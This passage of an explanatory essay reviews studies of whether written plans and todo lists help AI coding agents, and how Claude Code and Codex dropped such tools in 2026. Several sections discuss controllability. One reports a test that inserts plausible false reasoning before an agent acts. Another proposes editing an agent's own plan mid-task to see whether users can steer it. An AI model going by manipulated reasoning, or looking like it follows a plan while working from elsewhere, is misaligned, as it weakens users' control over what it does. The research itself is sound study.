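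The cost side depends on how the developer penalises length. Cursor subtracts a penalty based on x, a weighted total that includes reasoning tokens, tokens in tool calls, the number of tool calls and the number of turns:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Each additional unit of x lowers the reward by (1 + kx)^(−q), an amount that shrinks as the run gets longer. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for illustration, the first unit lowers the reward by 1 and a unit at x = 99 lowers it by 0.1. A todo update at the start of a short task would then reduce the reward ten times as much as the same update late in a long one. Such a penalty would discourage written plans most on small tasks, where an agent needs them least.

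Dividing by the standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does, can make even a tiny penalty matter. Suppose all four runs of an easy task succeed, but two of them lose 0.01 for including a todo list. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.99 and 0.99, with a mean of 0.995 and a standard deviation of 0.005. The advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training pushes against the lists as strongly as it would against failure. Cursor leaves out the division to avoid exaggerating small differences. The advantages are then +0.005 and −0.005, so training pushes only slightly against the lists.

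A developer can put the same model under pressure both to keep notes and to write less. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work through compaction, and reports that it scored higher than its predecessor on SWE-bench Verified at medium reasoning effort while using 30% fewer reasoning tokens. Such a model might learn to write careful summaries when compaction requires them and to write little the rest of the time.

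Sonnet 4.5 writes more summary text in shorter context windows, which fits this account. If the account is right, the habit should weaken in later models as training and products make wider use of long windows. Anthropic no longer charges extra for requests above 200,000 tokens on its models with a one-million-token window.

A direct test would train the same model twice with the same optional note tool, once with a short context window and once with a long one, and count the notes each version writes. Sun and colleagues came close to this, but they gave their long-window agent no branch tool, so they couldn't see whether it would have stopped using one.

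## Controlled tests of whether written plans help and are followed

The training experiments changed the models' weights, so a higher score could come from better notes or from better coding. To measure what a plan contributes, researchers need to keep the model fixed and remove the plan. Anthropic did this informally when it removed parts of a harness one by one and looked at a few builds. Fan and colleagues did it on 589 tasks, with four models they ran themselves.

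The models were three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral-Medium-3.5 (128 billion). Each attempted the 500 issues in SWE-Bench Verified and the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which agents complete from a command line. The researchers ran every task once with the plan tool and once without, keeping the 128,000-token context window, the other tools and the context management the same.

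### Turning the plan tool off

With planning on, the instructions tell the model to call update_plan first if the task has about three or more steps. A reminder repeats this on the first turn. Before each later turn, the harness inserts the current plan but doesn't keep that copy in the conversation. With a 100-token plan, the context on turn 70 therefore contains one inserted copy instead of nearly 7,000 tokens of mostly outdated ones. The model's own calls to update_plan stay in the conversation like any other tool call.

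Turning planning off removed the tool, the instructions, the reminders and the inserted plan together, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. In both conditions, the system prompt still gave a general workflow of exploring the code, reading a file before changing it, making small edits, running tests and writing a summary. The models could also still plan in their reasoning text. If the harness summarised a long conversation, the summary had headings for pending work and the next step. The experiment removed a list of steps for the particular task, which the model kept up to date and saw at every turn.

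| Model | Benchmark | Success without the plan tool | Success with it | Cost per task without it | Cost per task with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | SWE-Bench Verified | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | SWE-Bench Verified | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | SWE-Bench Verified | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | SWE-Bench Verified | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |
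| Nemotron-3 30B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 9.0% | 13.5% | $0.08 | $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 28.1% | 28.1% | $0.38 | $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.1% | 44.9% | $2.52 | $2.43 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 39.3% | 37.1% | $3.71 | $2.22 |

Only one of the eight differences in success was statistically significant. With the plan tool, the smallest model solved 58 more issues on SWE-Bench Verified, nearly twice as many as without it. The other three models solved 13, 10 and 2 fewer issues with it. These small losses could be due to chance, but one run per task is too few to rule out a real loss of one or two percentage points. On Terminal-Bench, the largest difference was four tasks.

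The plan tool helped the two strongest models mainly by lowering their costs. On SWE-Bench Verified, the cost per solved issue fell from $4.88 to $3.54 for the largest Nemotron and from $6.74 to $4.58 for Mistral. For the smallest model, it rose from about $0.15 to $0.36 because the model worked for longer and still failed on most issues.

### Where the runs stopped

To see what had changed, Fan and colleagues had a language model label each turn by its purpose, such as finding the relevant code, fixing it or checking the fix. Half of the smallest model's runs on SWE-Bench Verified ended within five turns without the plan tool, while the median run with it lasted 40 turns. The share of runs that ended before the model had edited any file fell from 68.6% to 27.8%. Ending a run without editing a file is an extreme form of the early stopping that Anthropic's feature list was meant to prevent.

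A list with four pending items gives a model a reason to continue, but the smallest model may have kept working because the harness reminded it at every turn to update the plan and mark tasks as completed, rather than because of what was on the list. A fixed message such as "keep working until you have edited the code and run the tests" might have had much the same effect, but Fan and colleagues didn't test one.

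The medium-sized Nemotron doesn't fit the pattern. With the plan tool, the share of its SWE-Bench runs that ended without an edit rose from 15.6% to 24.4%. The evidence that the plan tool keeps weaker models working therefore comes mostly from one model.

The plan tool shortened the median run on SWE-Bench Verified from 108 turns to 74 for the largest Nemotron and from 68 to 53 for Mistral. Most of the turns it removed came after the model had edited the code and was checking its work. A plan that ends with "run the tests" gives the model a natural place to stop, while a model without one may keep thinking of more things to check. Most of those extra checks must have been redundant, since the success rate hardly changed.

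On Terminal-Bench, the plan tool extended some runs that would have ended too soon and shortened others that would have gone on too long. The balance between these effects differed by model, so the smallest model's cost rose by 75% while Mistral's fell by about 40%.

Fan and colleagues didn't test a leading closed model such as Claude or GPT, so we can't tell from their results what would happen if Anthropic or OpenAI removed the plan tool from their own products. They also removed the tool only at the largest of their four context window sizes, so they didn't measure its value as memory when the window is small.

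The stronger models' results are consistent with planning having moved into either reasoning text or activations. The test can't distinguish between these because removing the tool leaves both available. Comparing models can't isolate the effect of training either, because a model with 550 billion parameters differs from one with 30 billion in size as well as training.

### When a full record replaces the notes

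*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing notes as memory. Its coding agents played ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark with 25 public games whose rules the player has to discover. Each game board is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the agent can take up to 500 actions per game. The score for each level is the ratio of a human player's number of actions to the agent's, squared and capped, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human earns 25%.

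The basic agent could keep notes and programs in its workspace. In another version, the harness recorded the agent's summarised plan, the action and the resulting board after every action, in a log the agent could search with ordinary tools. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, scored 24.0% without the log and 41.2% with it. The log raised the scores of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 by between 15.7 and 21.0 points, so an external record helped even models much stronger than those in Fan and colleagues' study.

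The researchers then restricted the agent's own note-taking in two ways:

- They took away the tools for writing and editing files from the agent with the log. GPT-5.5's score fell by 2.9 points, from 41.2% to 38.3%.
- They cleared the workspace after every call to the model. The agent with the log hardly changed, scoring 40.7%. The agent without the log fell by about four points, from 24.0% to 19.9%.

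The 2.9-point loss is smaller than the uncertainty in the full agent's score (±3.5 points). The agent also still had Python, which can write files unless blocked. The four-point loss comes from only two runs with a cleared workspace, but it fits how the agents used their tools. Without the log, 30.3% of the agent's tool calls wrote files, compared with 4.6% with it.

The agent's notes were therefore useful mainly when it had no better record to consult. But the log summarized the agent's plan at every action, so neither restriction removed written plans. Fox and colleagues tested whether an agent has to keep its own notes. To test whether it needs written plans, they would have to leave the plans out of the log.

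The agents used this log much more than Fan and colleagues' models used their tool for retrieving old outputs. About a fifth of GPT-5.5's tool calls accessed the log, often through a search command or a short program. This may be partly because models have had a lot of practice with such commands. The agents may also have had more reason to look, because working out a rule of the game might require comparing boards from hundreds of actions earlier, whereas a coding agent can get much of what it needs from the repository.

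### Planning everything first, or one step at a time

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) examined how far ahead a plan should reach by comparing two extremes on questions that need several look-ups. One such question is whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. The agent has to look up Google's employee count, find Instagram's parent, look up that company's count and compare the two.

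A step-by-step agent, as in ReAct, chooses one look-up, gets the result and then chooses the next. The other agent writes all four look-ups at the start, and the harness runs them in order without calling the model between them. If a look-up fails or finds nothing, the model receives the results so far and writes a new plan for the rest.

The two methods had similar accuracy, scoring within three percentage points of each other in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The step-by-step agent used 1.3 to 4.7 times as many input tokens as the full plan, because it resends its instructions and tool definitions with each call to the model.

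Some exceptions favored full plans, and others favored working step by step. On GrailQA, a set of questions about a structured database, Gemini-3-Flash scored 84.5% with full plans and 69.1% step by step. It repeated an identical call on 29.3% of the questions when it worked step by step, compared with 1.9% when it planned in full. ReAct agents had shown a similar weakness in 2022. Otani and colleagues suggest that rewriting the whole remaining plan encourages the model to change its approach, while choosing only the next call makes it easy to retry the last one. On the HotpotQA questions, however, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B scored 3.2 and 9.8 points higher working step by step.

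These tasks suit full plans because a failed look-up usually returns nothing, which makes the failure easy to notice. A coding plan can go wrong even when every command succeeds. For example, if three date parsers differ on purpose, an agent can merge them without an error and discover the mistake only later, if at all. An agent that replans only after a failure would continue with its original plan. According to the paper, step-by-step planning is likely to remain useful in exploratory work.

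### Training an agent to decide when to plan

Most coding agents fall between these extremes, writing a plan and revising it now and then. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested how often an agent should plan, using Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft, and a task of finding a route through a partly hidden network. They prompted a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to write a plan every step, every two steps, every four steps and so on, or never. In both tasks, the agent performed best at an intermediate frequency. In the route-finding task, the agent that planned at every step doubled back most often.

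They explain this by comparing costs and benefits. Let p be the plan the agent already has, p′ a new one, and V the reward it can expect from following each in context c. Replanning is worthwhile if

E[V(c, p′)] − V(c, p) > cost of tokens + cost of delay + cost of instability

Instability is the harm done by changing course too often. It increases with more frequent planning and decreases as the plans get better. The older plan becomes less useful as the situation changes, so the benefit of replacing it tends to grow with time and after surprises.

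Models asked to plan only when necessary tended to plan always or never. The researchers therefore trained a smaller Llama model, with eight billion parameters, in two stages. They first had it imitate 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned at varying intervals. Then they used reinforcement learning that rewarded progress in the game and penalized tokens spent on plans.

To isolate the effect of the plans, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same games with the plans deleted. The copy that had seen plans learned faster from the examples and also outperformed the other after reinforcement learning. But when the researchers skipped the training on examples, a model prompted to plan did worse after reinforcement learning than one that only acted. The small model had to learn from examples what a useful plan looked like, because rewarding success alone did not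 make its plans useful. Similarly, developers of the note-taking agents had to supply a format and often examples of its use.

Raising the penalty on plan tokens led the model to write fewer and shorter plans, without much loss of performance. Paglieri and colleagues take this as a sign that trained agents begin to plan internally, but the result also has other possible explanations. The agent's latest plan stays in its context until it writes another, so an agent that plans less often may still be following an earlier plan. The plans it stopped writing may also not have helped much. Deleting the remaining plan from the trained agent's context would help distinguish these explanations. If the agent still played as well, it would not need the written plan, though it might be reacting to each situation without planning at all.

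### How closely agents follow a plan

An agent can ignore a good plan. Otani and colleagues' full-plan agent has little chance to do so, because the harness carries out the planned calls. With a todo list or plan file, nothing forces the model's next command to match the next step.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents followed a plan in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent. The standard plan, given in the system prompt, had four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. They ran four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) with this plan, with no plan and with six variations. Software labelled each command by phase, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two human annotators on a sample of 320 actions.

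Their compliance score is the cube root of the product of three fractions:

- Coverage is the share of the planned phases that the agent carried out.
- Order is the share of the phases that the agent first reached in the right sequence.
- Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of planned and unplanned phases together, so it falls when the agent adds phases of its own.

In one run, the agent wrote tests to reproduce the bug before looking through the code, then patched and validated. It covered all four phases and added no others, but only three were in the right order, so it scored (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91, though its patch failed. Another agent only looked through the code and patched it. With coverage and order both at 0.5, it scored about 0.63. The score measures whether the agent did the right kinds of things in the right order, not how well it did them.

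Compliance varied a lot between models. Devstral-small followed the four phases in order most consistently, though it added phases such as running the repository's existing tests. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug on easy issues and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied significantly more in successful runs than in failed ones, but the other two models did not. GPT-5 mini, if anything, complied slightly more in failed runs, probably because those issues were harder.

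The researchers learned more by changing the plan:

| Change to the plan | What the agents did | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it entirely | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini kept most of the workflow; the DeepSeek models mostly navigated and patched | Small drop for the first two, larger for the DeepSeek models |
| Remove the reproduction phase | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often reproduced the bug anyway, but less than with no plan at all | Drop for all four |
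| Put the patch before reproduction | DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to the patch; Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first | DeepSeek-V3 almost unchanged; moderate drop for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini |
| Repeat the plan every five steps | DeepSeek-V3 complied more; the others changed little | Rise for all four |

The agents were evidently sensitive to the plan, but they mixed it with a workflow they had learned in training. The clearest case is Devstral-small, which would not patch first even though the plan put that step first. The DeepSeek models followed the plan less closely than the others, yet their performance fell the most when it was removed. A plan can apparently help an agent that skips half of it, perhaps by reminding the agent that there is more to do than write a patch.

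Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad plan does more harm than no plan, but their comparison is doubtful for DeepSeek-R1. When they removed the reproduction phase from the plan, the model produced malformed tool calls in 349 runs, and the harness ended many of those runs. The change had disrupted the model's tool use, which is a different problem from following bad advice. Better evidence comes from issues that models solved only without the plan. In the cases the researchers examined, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty test for the bug and then try patch after patch to satisfy it. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though the researchers note that it may have seen some of these solutions in training.

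Repeating the plan every five steps helped here, but in the Claude Code team's experience, reminders at the same interval made newer models too rigid. The difference may be because the models tested here were older or smaller, and the reminder contained a general workflow that suits almost any bug rather than a list of steps for one task.

The results also show why Fan and colleagues' comparison came out differently. Fan and colleagues removed the model's own list but left a similar general workflow in the prompt, whereas Liu and colleagues removed the workflow itself. Models that hadn't fully learned that workflow in training then lost information that a list of their own might not have supplied.

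### Changing an agent's own plan

In Liu and colleagues' study, the developer wrote the plan. When an agent writes its own plan, a match between the plan and the agent's actions doesn't show that the plan influenced them. Suppose a model's reasoning text or activations already contain the intention to switch the callers to a new parser and then run the tests. That intention can produce both the todo list and the commands, so the list would predict the agent's behaviour perfectly even if it had no further effect on the model.

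Editing the list separates these possibilities. Changing a step should change what the agent does if the list guides it, but not if the list only records an intention held elsewhere. In the second case, a user can still read the list to see what the agent is about to do. But editing a step, as Devin's interface allows, helps the user control the agent only if the agent works from the text.

A brief search in October 2026 found no study that edits, shuffles or falsifies a coding agent's own plan partway through a task and measures what the agent does next. Experiments in other settings suggest what such a study might find. Paglieri and colleagues replaced their Crafter agent's plans with plans written by people. After reinforcement learning, the agent followed these well enough to collect diamonds, which it had never done in unaided runs. In one example, it sealed itself in a cave for the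 night, which it had never done during training. The substituted plans could therefore direct the agent, but this was a demonstration, with no count of how often the agent failed to follow them.

*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports a test of whether a model follows false reasoning. In 400 choices between two actions in the household game ALFWorld, the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong argument for one action just before the model chose. The original model took that action 81.75% of the time, and 28.25% of the time after training with the paper's method. The trained model's own reasoning still helped it, with accuracy of 86.50% when it wrote its reasoning and 80.75% with none. A coding agent trained in a similar way might also check a plan more critically before following it. That would help when the plan is wrong, but it would also make the plan a weaker means of controlling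 the agent.

Controlled tests of written plans could use the method in *ReplayRCA* (2026), which investigates failures by restoring an agent to an earlier point in a task, replacing one action and letting the agent continue. It compares the results with a placebo, in which the agent keeps its original action and continues afresh from the same point. Without the placebo, a researcher could mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the change. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests internal planning in a similar way, altering a game-playing agent's activations to make it form and carry out worse plans.

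A test on coding agents could combine these ideas:

1. Run the agent until it has written a plan and completed a step or two.
2. Save the files and the conversation.
3. Make several copies, change the plan in some of them and leave it alone in the others.
4. Let the agent continue many times from each copy, and record whether it does what the changed plan calls for.

In the refactor that merges three date parsers, the researcher might stop the run after the agent has written the shared parser. The agent would still have to switch the callers to that parser, make it accept blank dates and run the tests.

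| Kind of edit | Change to the plan | What the agent should do if the plan guides it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Accept blank dates" becomes "Let the parser take empty dates" | The same as before |
| Shuffling | "Accept blank dates" moves before "Switch the callers" | Change the parser first |
| Harmless addition | Add "Put the parser's tests in their own file" | Create the file |
| False status | Mark "Accept blank dates" as completed | Leave the parser rejecting them |
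| False content | "Accept blank dates" becomes "Reject blank dates with an error" | Make the parser raise an error |

The effect of an edit is the share of runs that follow it, minus the share of placebo runs that do the same thing. If 14 of 20 runs create the separate test file after the addition, and one of 20 does so with the original plan, the effect is 65 percentage points. If the counts are two and one, the effect is only 5 points, and the plan has little influence on what the agent does.

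The harmless edits test a plan's influence on the agent better than the false ones do. An agent that reads "reject blank dates", notices that the export script needs blank dates and accepts them anyway may be using the plan sensibly. It has no such reason to depart from the plan when an edit changes only where the tests go or which of two independent steps comes first, because nothing in the repository settles those choices. The false edits measure whether an agent checks its plan against the code, which developers also need to know.

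The conversation also still contains the agent's original tool call and any reasoning that led to it. If the researcher edits only the newest copy of the plan, the agent sees two conflicting versions and may guess that someone has tampered with one. The researcher should therefore edit every copy, then repeat the runs with the earlier reasoning removed as well. If the edits make a difference only once the reasoning is gone, the agent had been working mainly from its reasoning text. If the edits make little difference either way, the agent may be working out the steps afresh from the task and the code, or following a habit from training as Devstral-small did. Repeating the test after compaction, when less of the original conversation remains, would show whether the agent relies on the list more as its other sources disappear.

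An agent that ignored every edit to its plan might still have benefited from writing it. Writing the plan could have helped the agent notice a missing step or choose a better approach, and its code would already reflect that by the time of the edit. Detecting this benefit requires a comparison with runs in which the agent never wrote a plan, as in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

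## The removal of todo lists for newer models in 2026

Fan and colleagues removed the plan tool from open models, and Anthropic made a similar change in August 2026, when Claude Code stopped offering a todo tool to the newest Claude models by default. Older models kept theirs. The reason Anthropic gives in its documentation is that newer models can keep track of multi-step work without a written list, but it includes no test results there. Less than seven months before the change, Anthropic had replaced TodoWrite with a more elaborate set of tools for the same job.

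### From TodoWrite to Tasks

Anthropic replaced TodoWrite in Claude Code with a new system called Tasks on 22 January, according to its changelog (Anthropic, 2026). The next day, it added a setting that let users temporarily keep the old system. The Claude Code team had found TodoWrite too rigid for newer models and unsuited to several agents sharing a list. Anthropic says todos keep the model on track, while tasks help agents communicate. One task can depend on another, and sub-agents can share updates.

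TodoWrite had one call, which rewrote the whole list. Tasks has four:

| Call | What the model does with it | In the refactor that merges three date parsers |
|---|---|---|
| TaskCreate | Adds one task, which starts as pending | Add "Accept blank dates" |
| TaskUpdate | Changes one task's status to in_progress, completed or deleted | Mark "Accept blank dates" as completed |
| TaskList | Reads back the list | See which steps remain |
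| TaskGet | Reads one task in full | Check what "Accept blank dates" involves |

The harness gives each new task an ID, which TodoWrite's items lacked, and the model uses the ID to update the task. A dependency can record that "Run the tests" has to wait for "Accept blank dates". A single agent working down a list gains little from this, but two agents sharing a list need to know which tasks they can start.

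TaskList also makes the list easier to recover after compaction. The harness has to store the tasks outside the model's context to answer a TaskList call, so the model can retrieve them if it makes the call.

These gains require more calls. In the refactor, the agent makes 15 calls to create, start and complete five tasks, compared with seven when each call rewrote the whole list. At three calls per task, Claude Code's example of ten type errors would take 30 calls instead of 11. Each call is shorter because it covers a single task, and the model can send several at once, so the number of turns need not rise as much.

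Anthropic also says that Claude Code corrects some wrong field names before running a call, such as task_id where the tool expects taskId. Models evidently got the format slightly wrong often enough to justify correcting it, so they had probably not practised using these exact tools very thoroughly in training.

### The August removal

On 14 August, Anthropic removed Tasks and TodoWrite from Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and newer models. The change came in Claude Code version 2.1.233 (Ishikawa, 2026, *Claude Code v2.1.233 Major Update*). The change did not affect sub-agents or background work. Users could restore the tools by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TODO_TOOLS` to 1.

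On 10 September, Anthropic replaced the August rule, which named the models that lost the tools, with a list of the models that keep them: the Claude 3 models, Opus 4.0 to 4.7, Sonnet 4.0 to 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. According to the documentation, this default applies from version 2.1.268, and any model that Claude Code doesn't recognise also lacks the tools.

Some people run other companies' models through Claude Code, so the September rule can remove the todo list from a small open model. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the smallest model gained the most from having a list. Better tracking therefore can't be the reason for removing the tools from a model like that. Anthropic probably chose the rule so that it wouldn't have to update a list of models with each new Claude release.

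For the newest models, Anthropic's documentation advises turning the todo tools back on only for an application that reads the calls to log what the agent does or display its progress. It does not recommend them as a way to improve the agent's work.

OpenAI may have made the same change about two weeks later. Vaughan (2026), in *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In*, reports that pre-release versions of Codex from 31 August leave its planning tool off by default, with a setting to restore it. This is weaker evidence than Anthropic's changelog because it comes from a personal blog and concerns pre-release software. Vaughan points out that nobody reads the on-screen plan when Codex runs automatically, for example to review code on a server. Calls to the tool still use part of the run's budget and lengthen the prompt. But a list can help the model even when no person reads it.

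### One task with and without the tools

Ishikawa, who works at the Japanese cloud company Classmethod, published measurements from the same task before and after the August change.

| Measure | With the task tools | Without them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 7 | 5 | −29% |
| Output tokens | 2,286 | 1,373 | −40% |
| Cost | $0.405 | $0.323 | −20% |

Ishikawa calls the saving approximately 25%, which matches the 8.2-cent difference as a share of the new cost, but the difference is 20% of the old cost.

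Without the tools, Claude made ten fewer calls to create and update tasks but took only two fewer turns, so with them it must have sent several of these calls together or alongside other work. The 913 output tokens saved would cost less than five cents even at $50 per million, Anthropic's price for Fable 5.1, so they explain only part of the saving. The rest presumably came from the input, because the harness sent the conversation to the model fewer times and no longer included the definitions of the task tools.

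Ishikawa gives one figure for each condition and doesn't name the task or the model. An agent can easily take seven turns on one run and five on the next for the same request, so part of the difference could be chance. The task was also very short. An agent has little to keep track of over five turns, so a list adds to the cost with little chance to help. On the longer tasks in Fan and colleagues' study, the two strongest models cost less to run with a plan tool. Removing the list could therefore lower costs on short tasks but raise them on long ones.

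### A harness that lost its sprints and kept its planner

An Anthropic engineer had already removed planning aids from a harness one at a time. Anthropic describes three agents that built complete applications together:

- The planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. The engineer told it to be ambitious but to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in those would carry through to the code.
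- The generator wrote the application in "sprints", each covering one feature, and checked its own work at the end of each sprint.
- The evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would, and graded it on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below a set threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received detailed feedback.

Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two agents exchanged files until they agreed. The engineer added this step because the specification was deliberately too general to test against.

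The first version used Opus 4.5. The planner turned a one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games into a specification with 16 features over ten sprints. The agreement for the third sprint had 27 criteria. The engineer also gave the same request to a single agent, which produced a program that looked reasonable, but nothing in the game responded to the controls. The three agents produced a game that worked, although the engineer got stuck at a wall too high to jump. The three-agent run cost more than 20 times as much, and it had an evaluator as well as a planner, so the comparison doesn't show how much the plan contributed.

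The engineer then tried to simplify the harness. Cutting it back radically made it perform worse, and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered. After that, the engineer removed one part at a time. Opus 4.6 came out during this work.

| Part of the harness | Earlier harness, Sonnet 4.5 | First version, Opus 4.5 | Later version, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Essential | Dropped | Dropped |
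| One feature at a time | Yes | Yes, in sprints | Dropped |
| Specification | Supplied by the user | Written by the planner | Written by the planner |
| Separate evaluator | No | Checked each sprint | Checked the finished build |

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight" by Opus 4.5. Without sprints, Opus 4.6 worked coherently for over two hours on a program for composing and mixing music. The full run took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found that the user couldn't drag clips along the timeline. In its second round of feedback, it reported that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound.

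The planner stayed because the generator built too little without it. Resets and sprints had helped earlier models keep working coherently, whereas the planner decided what to build. A todo list mostly helps a model keep working coherently, so this experience fits the later decision to remove todo lists.

But the planner had an instruction to be ambitious, while the generator working alone had only the user's short request, so some of the planner's benefit may have come from that instruction. Giving the generator the same instruction would help show whether it needed a separate planning stage. The engineer also removed the sprints while moving to a new model, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

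### Possible reasons for the removal

Anthropic's explanation is that newer models are better at keeping track. When it launched Opus 4.6, it claimed that the model planned more carefully and could sustain long tasks for longer. It also reported that the model was substantially better at finding information in long contexts, which reduces the need for reminders.

Cognition noticed a similar improvement in Devin. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti, who leads research at Cognition, says that before Fable 5, agents could stay on task for a few minutes, or perhaps an hour. With Fable 5, he left one working overnight and found that it had made real progress over eight hours. This is a customer's testimonial on Anthropic's site, and Alberti doesn't say whether the agent had a todo list.

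Longer context windows could also make the list less useful. In March, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a one-million-token window by default on three of its paid plans. By late August, Claude Code let Sonnet 5 conversations reach about 967,000 tokens before compacting them. Longer windows can't be the whole explanation, though, because Opus 4.7 also has a one-million-token window and kept the tools.

Anthropic was also simplifying Claude Code more broadly. In the interview *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar said that Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 received the shortened system prompt, while older models kept the full one. Anthropic later divided old and new models in much the same way when it removed the todo tools. Shihipar also said the team was trying to have fewer tools. Claude Code had about 20 in April, and Anthropic argued against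 adding more because each one gives the model another option to think about. Removing the four Task tools noticeably reduces a set of that size.

The interview also supports the idea that reminders had become too strong for newer models. Shihipar said that the old prompt over-constrained Claude and that instructions not to do something had a particularly strong effect. If a todo list had a similar effect, removing it would help even if the model planned exactly as before.

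In advice for GPT-5.6 quoted by Willison, OpenAI also reports benefits from simplification. Shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut costs by 33–67% in a sample of its internal tests with coding agents. Those tests changed the prompts as a whole, so they don't show how a todo list affects scores or costs.

The plan may also have moved into ordinary text. According to Ishikawa, Claude now explains its plan in prose and then proceeds. Alberti describes something similar in a database migration, where Fable 5 wrote out part of its plan by stating the conditions it would keep true throughout, and then kept to them. But Ishikawa's output was 40% shorter without the tools. If that count includes the model's reasoning text, any plan that moved there must have become much shorter, or the list had contained a lot of repetition.

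Internal planning would produce the same visible result. Anthropic says newer models track their work without a written list, but that doesn't establish where they track it.

The removal doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because Anthropic took the tool away and the models had no choice. If Opus 4.8 had been ignoring the tool before 14 August, that would suggest a weaker habit, but if it had been updating a list on every task, the habit was still there when Anthropic removed the tool. Anthropic hasn't published figures on how often the model used it.

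Wu told Willison that the team at Anthropic checks changes to the system prompt against external and internal tests, though without complete confidence in the result. The tests start by giving Claude the full codebase and a complete description of the task. If the team tested the removal this way, a good result would mean that the list wasn't needed for tasks that were already clearly specified. It would be weak evidence about work where the agent has to discover the steps as it goes.

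Outside researchers can test some of the explanations, since they can still turn the tools on. They could leave the tools available without any instruction to use them and count how often each model does. They could also vary the length of the context, because Claude Code lets users choose when compaction happens. Suppose S is the success rate, and the same model attempts the same long tasks in four conditions:

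(S with tools − S without tools at 200,000 tokens) − (S with tools − S without tools at 1,000,000 tokens)

If the tools add six percentage points at the shorter length and none at the longer one, the result is six, which would support the window explanation. A result near zero, with no benefit at either length, would suggest that the model tracks its work well enough even after compaction. The researchers would then need to remove earlier reasoning text or examine the activations to find out how.

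### The writing that remains

Anthropic kept plan mode when it removed the todo tools. In September, it added a command to the Visual Studio Code version of Claude Code that switches to plan mode or shows the session's current plan. According to the changelog, it was still changing how plans reach the model on 9 November. Since January, users have been able to choose where Claude Code stores its plan files.

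A small change to Claude Code suggests that these plans are becoming less important as memory. When a user accepted a plan, Claude Code used to offer to clear the context, so that work would start from the plan without the conversation that produced it. On 20 March, a week after the larger window became the default for many users of Opus 4.6, Anthropic hid this option by default. Anthropic didn't explain the decision, but the larger window left less reason to discard the conversation. The plan still gave the user a document to read and approve.

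In the months when Anthropic was removing todo lists for the current session, Claude Code began to write more notes for later ones, and Anthropic took more care over them. In February, Anthropic introduced automatic memory, which saves useful context as Claude works and recalls it later. The model keeps an index in MEMORY.md. In March, Anthropic added dates to the memory files so that Claude could judge which were out of date. The harness reads only a limited amount of the index, and at first it cut off anything beyond the limit without warning. In June, Anthropic added a reminder to shorten the file as it neared the limit, and since July, any write that exceeds the limit has produced an error.

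A harness can also keep the record itself. Anthropic's Managed Agents service stores a full log of each session outside the context window, and the agent can go back to any part of it, such as the events just before a particular action. Anthropic argues that nobody can know in advance which details a later turn will need, so compaction will sometimes discard the wrong ones. A full log keeps them all, much like the log that raised GPT-5.5's score in Fox and colleagues' experiments, but the agent still has to check it at the right time.

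Agents that work together still need to share text. The newest models have the shared list in Tasks only if a user turns it on, but they have other ways to coordinate. From 13 August, the day before the removal, a Claude Code sub-agent could by default start with a copy of the whole conversation, so the main agent had less to explain. Separate sessions can send each other messages. Claude can also write a workflow, a script that starts many sub-agents and gives each detailed instructions. The script is an external plan that the harness carries out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had coordinated through a shared message board.

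Codex users also kept notes outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work*, a guide from June 2026, describes how a developer named Jason Liu keeps a folder he calls a vault, with a TODO.md file and notes on people and projects. Codex updates the notes as work progresses and records each decision with the reason it matters. If the vault is on GitHub, Liu can review every change to see what Codex has recorded. He also keeps some conversations going for a long time, which preserves their history but can cost more than starting again.

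This TODO.md covers work across many conversations, while update_plan lists the steps of one task. The file would still be useful to a model that never needed a list within a task, because a new conversation doesn't contain what happened in the others.

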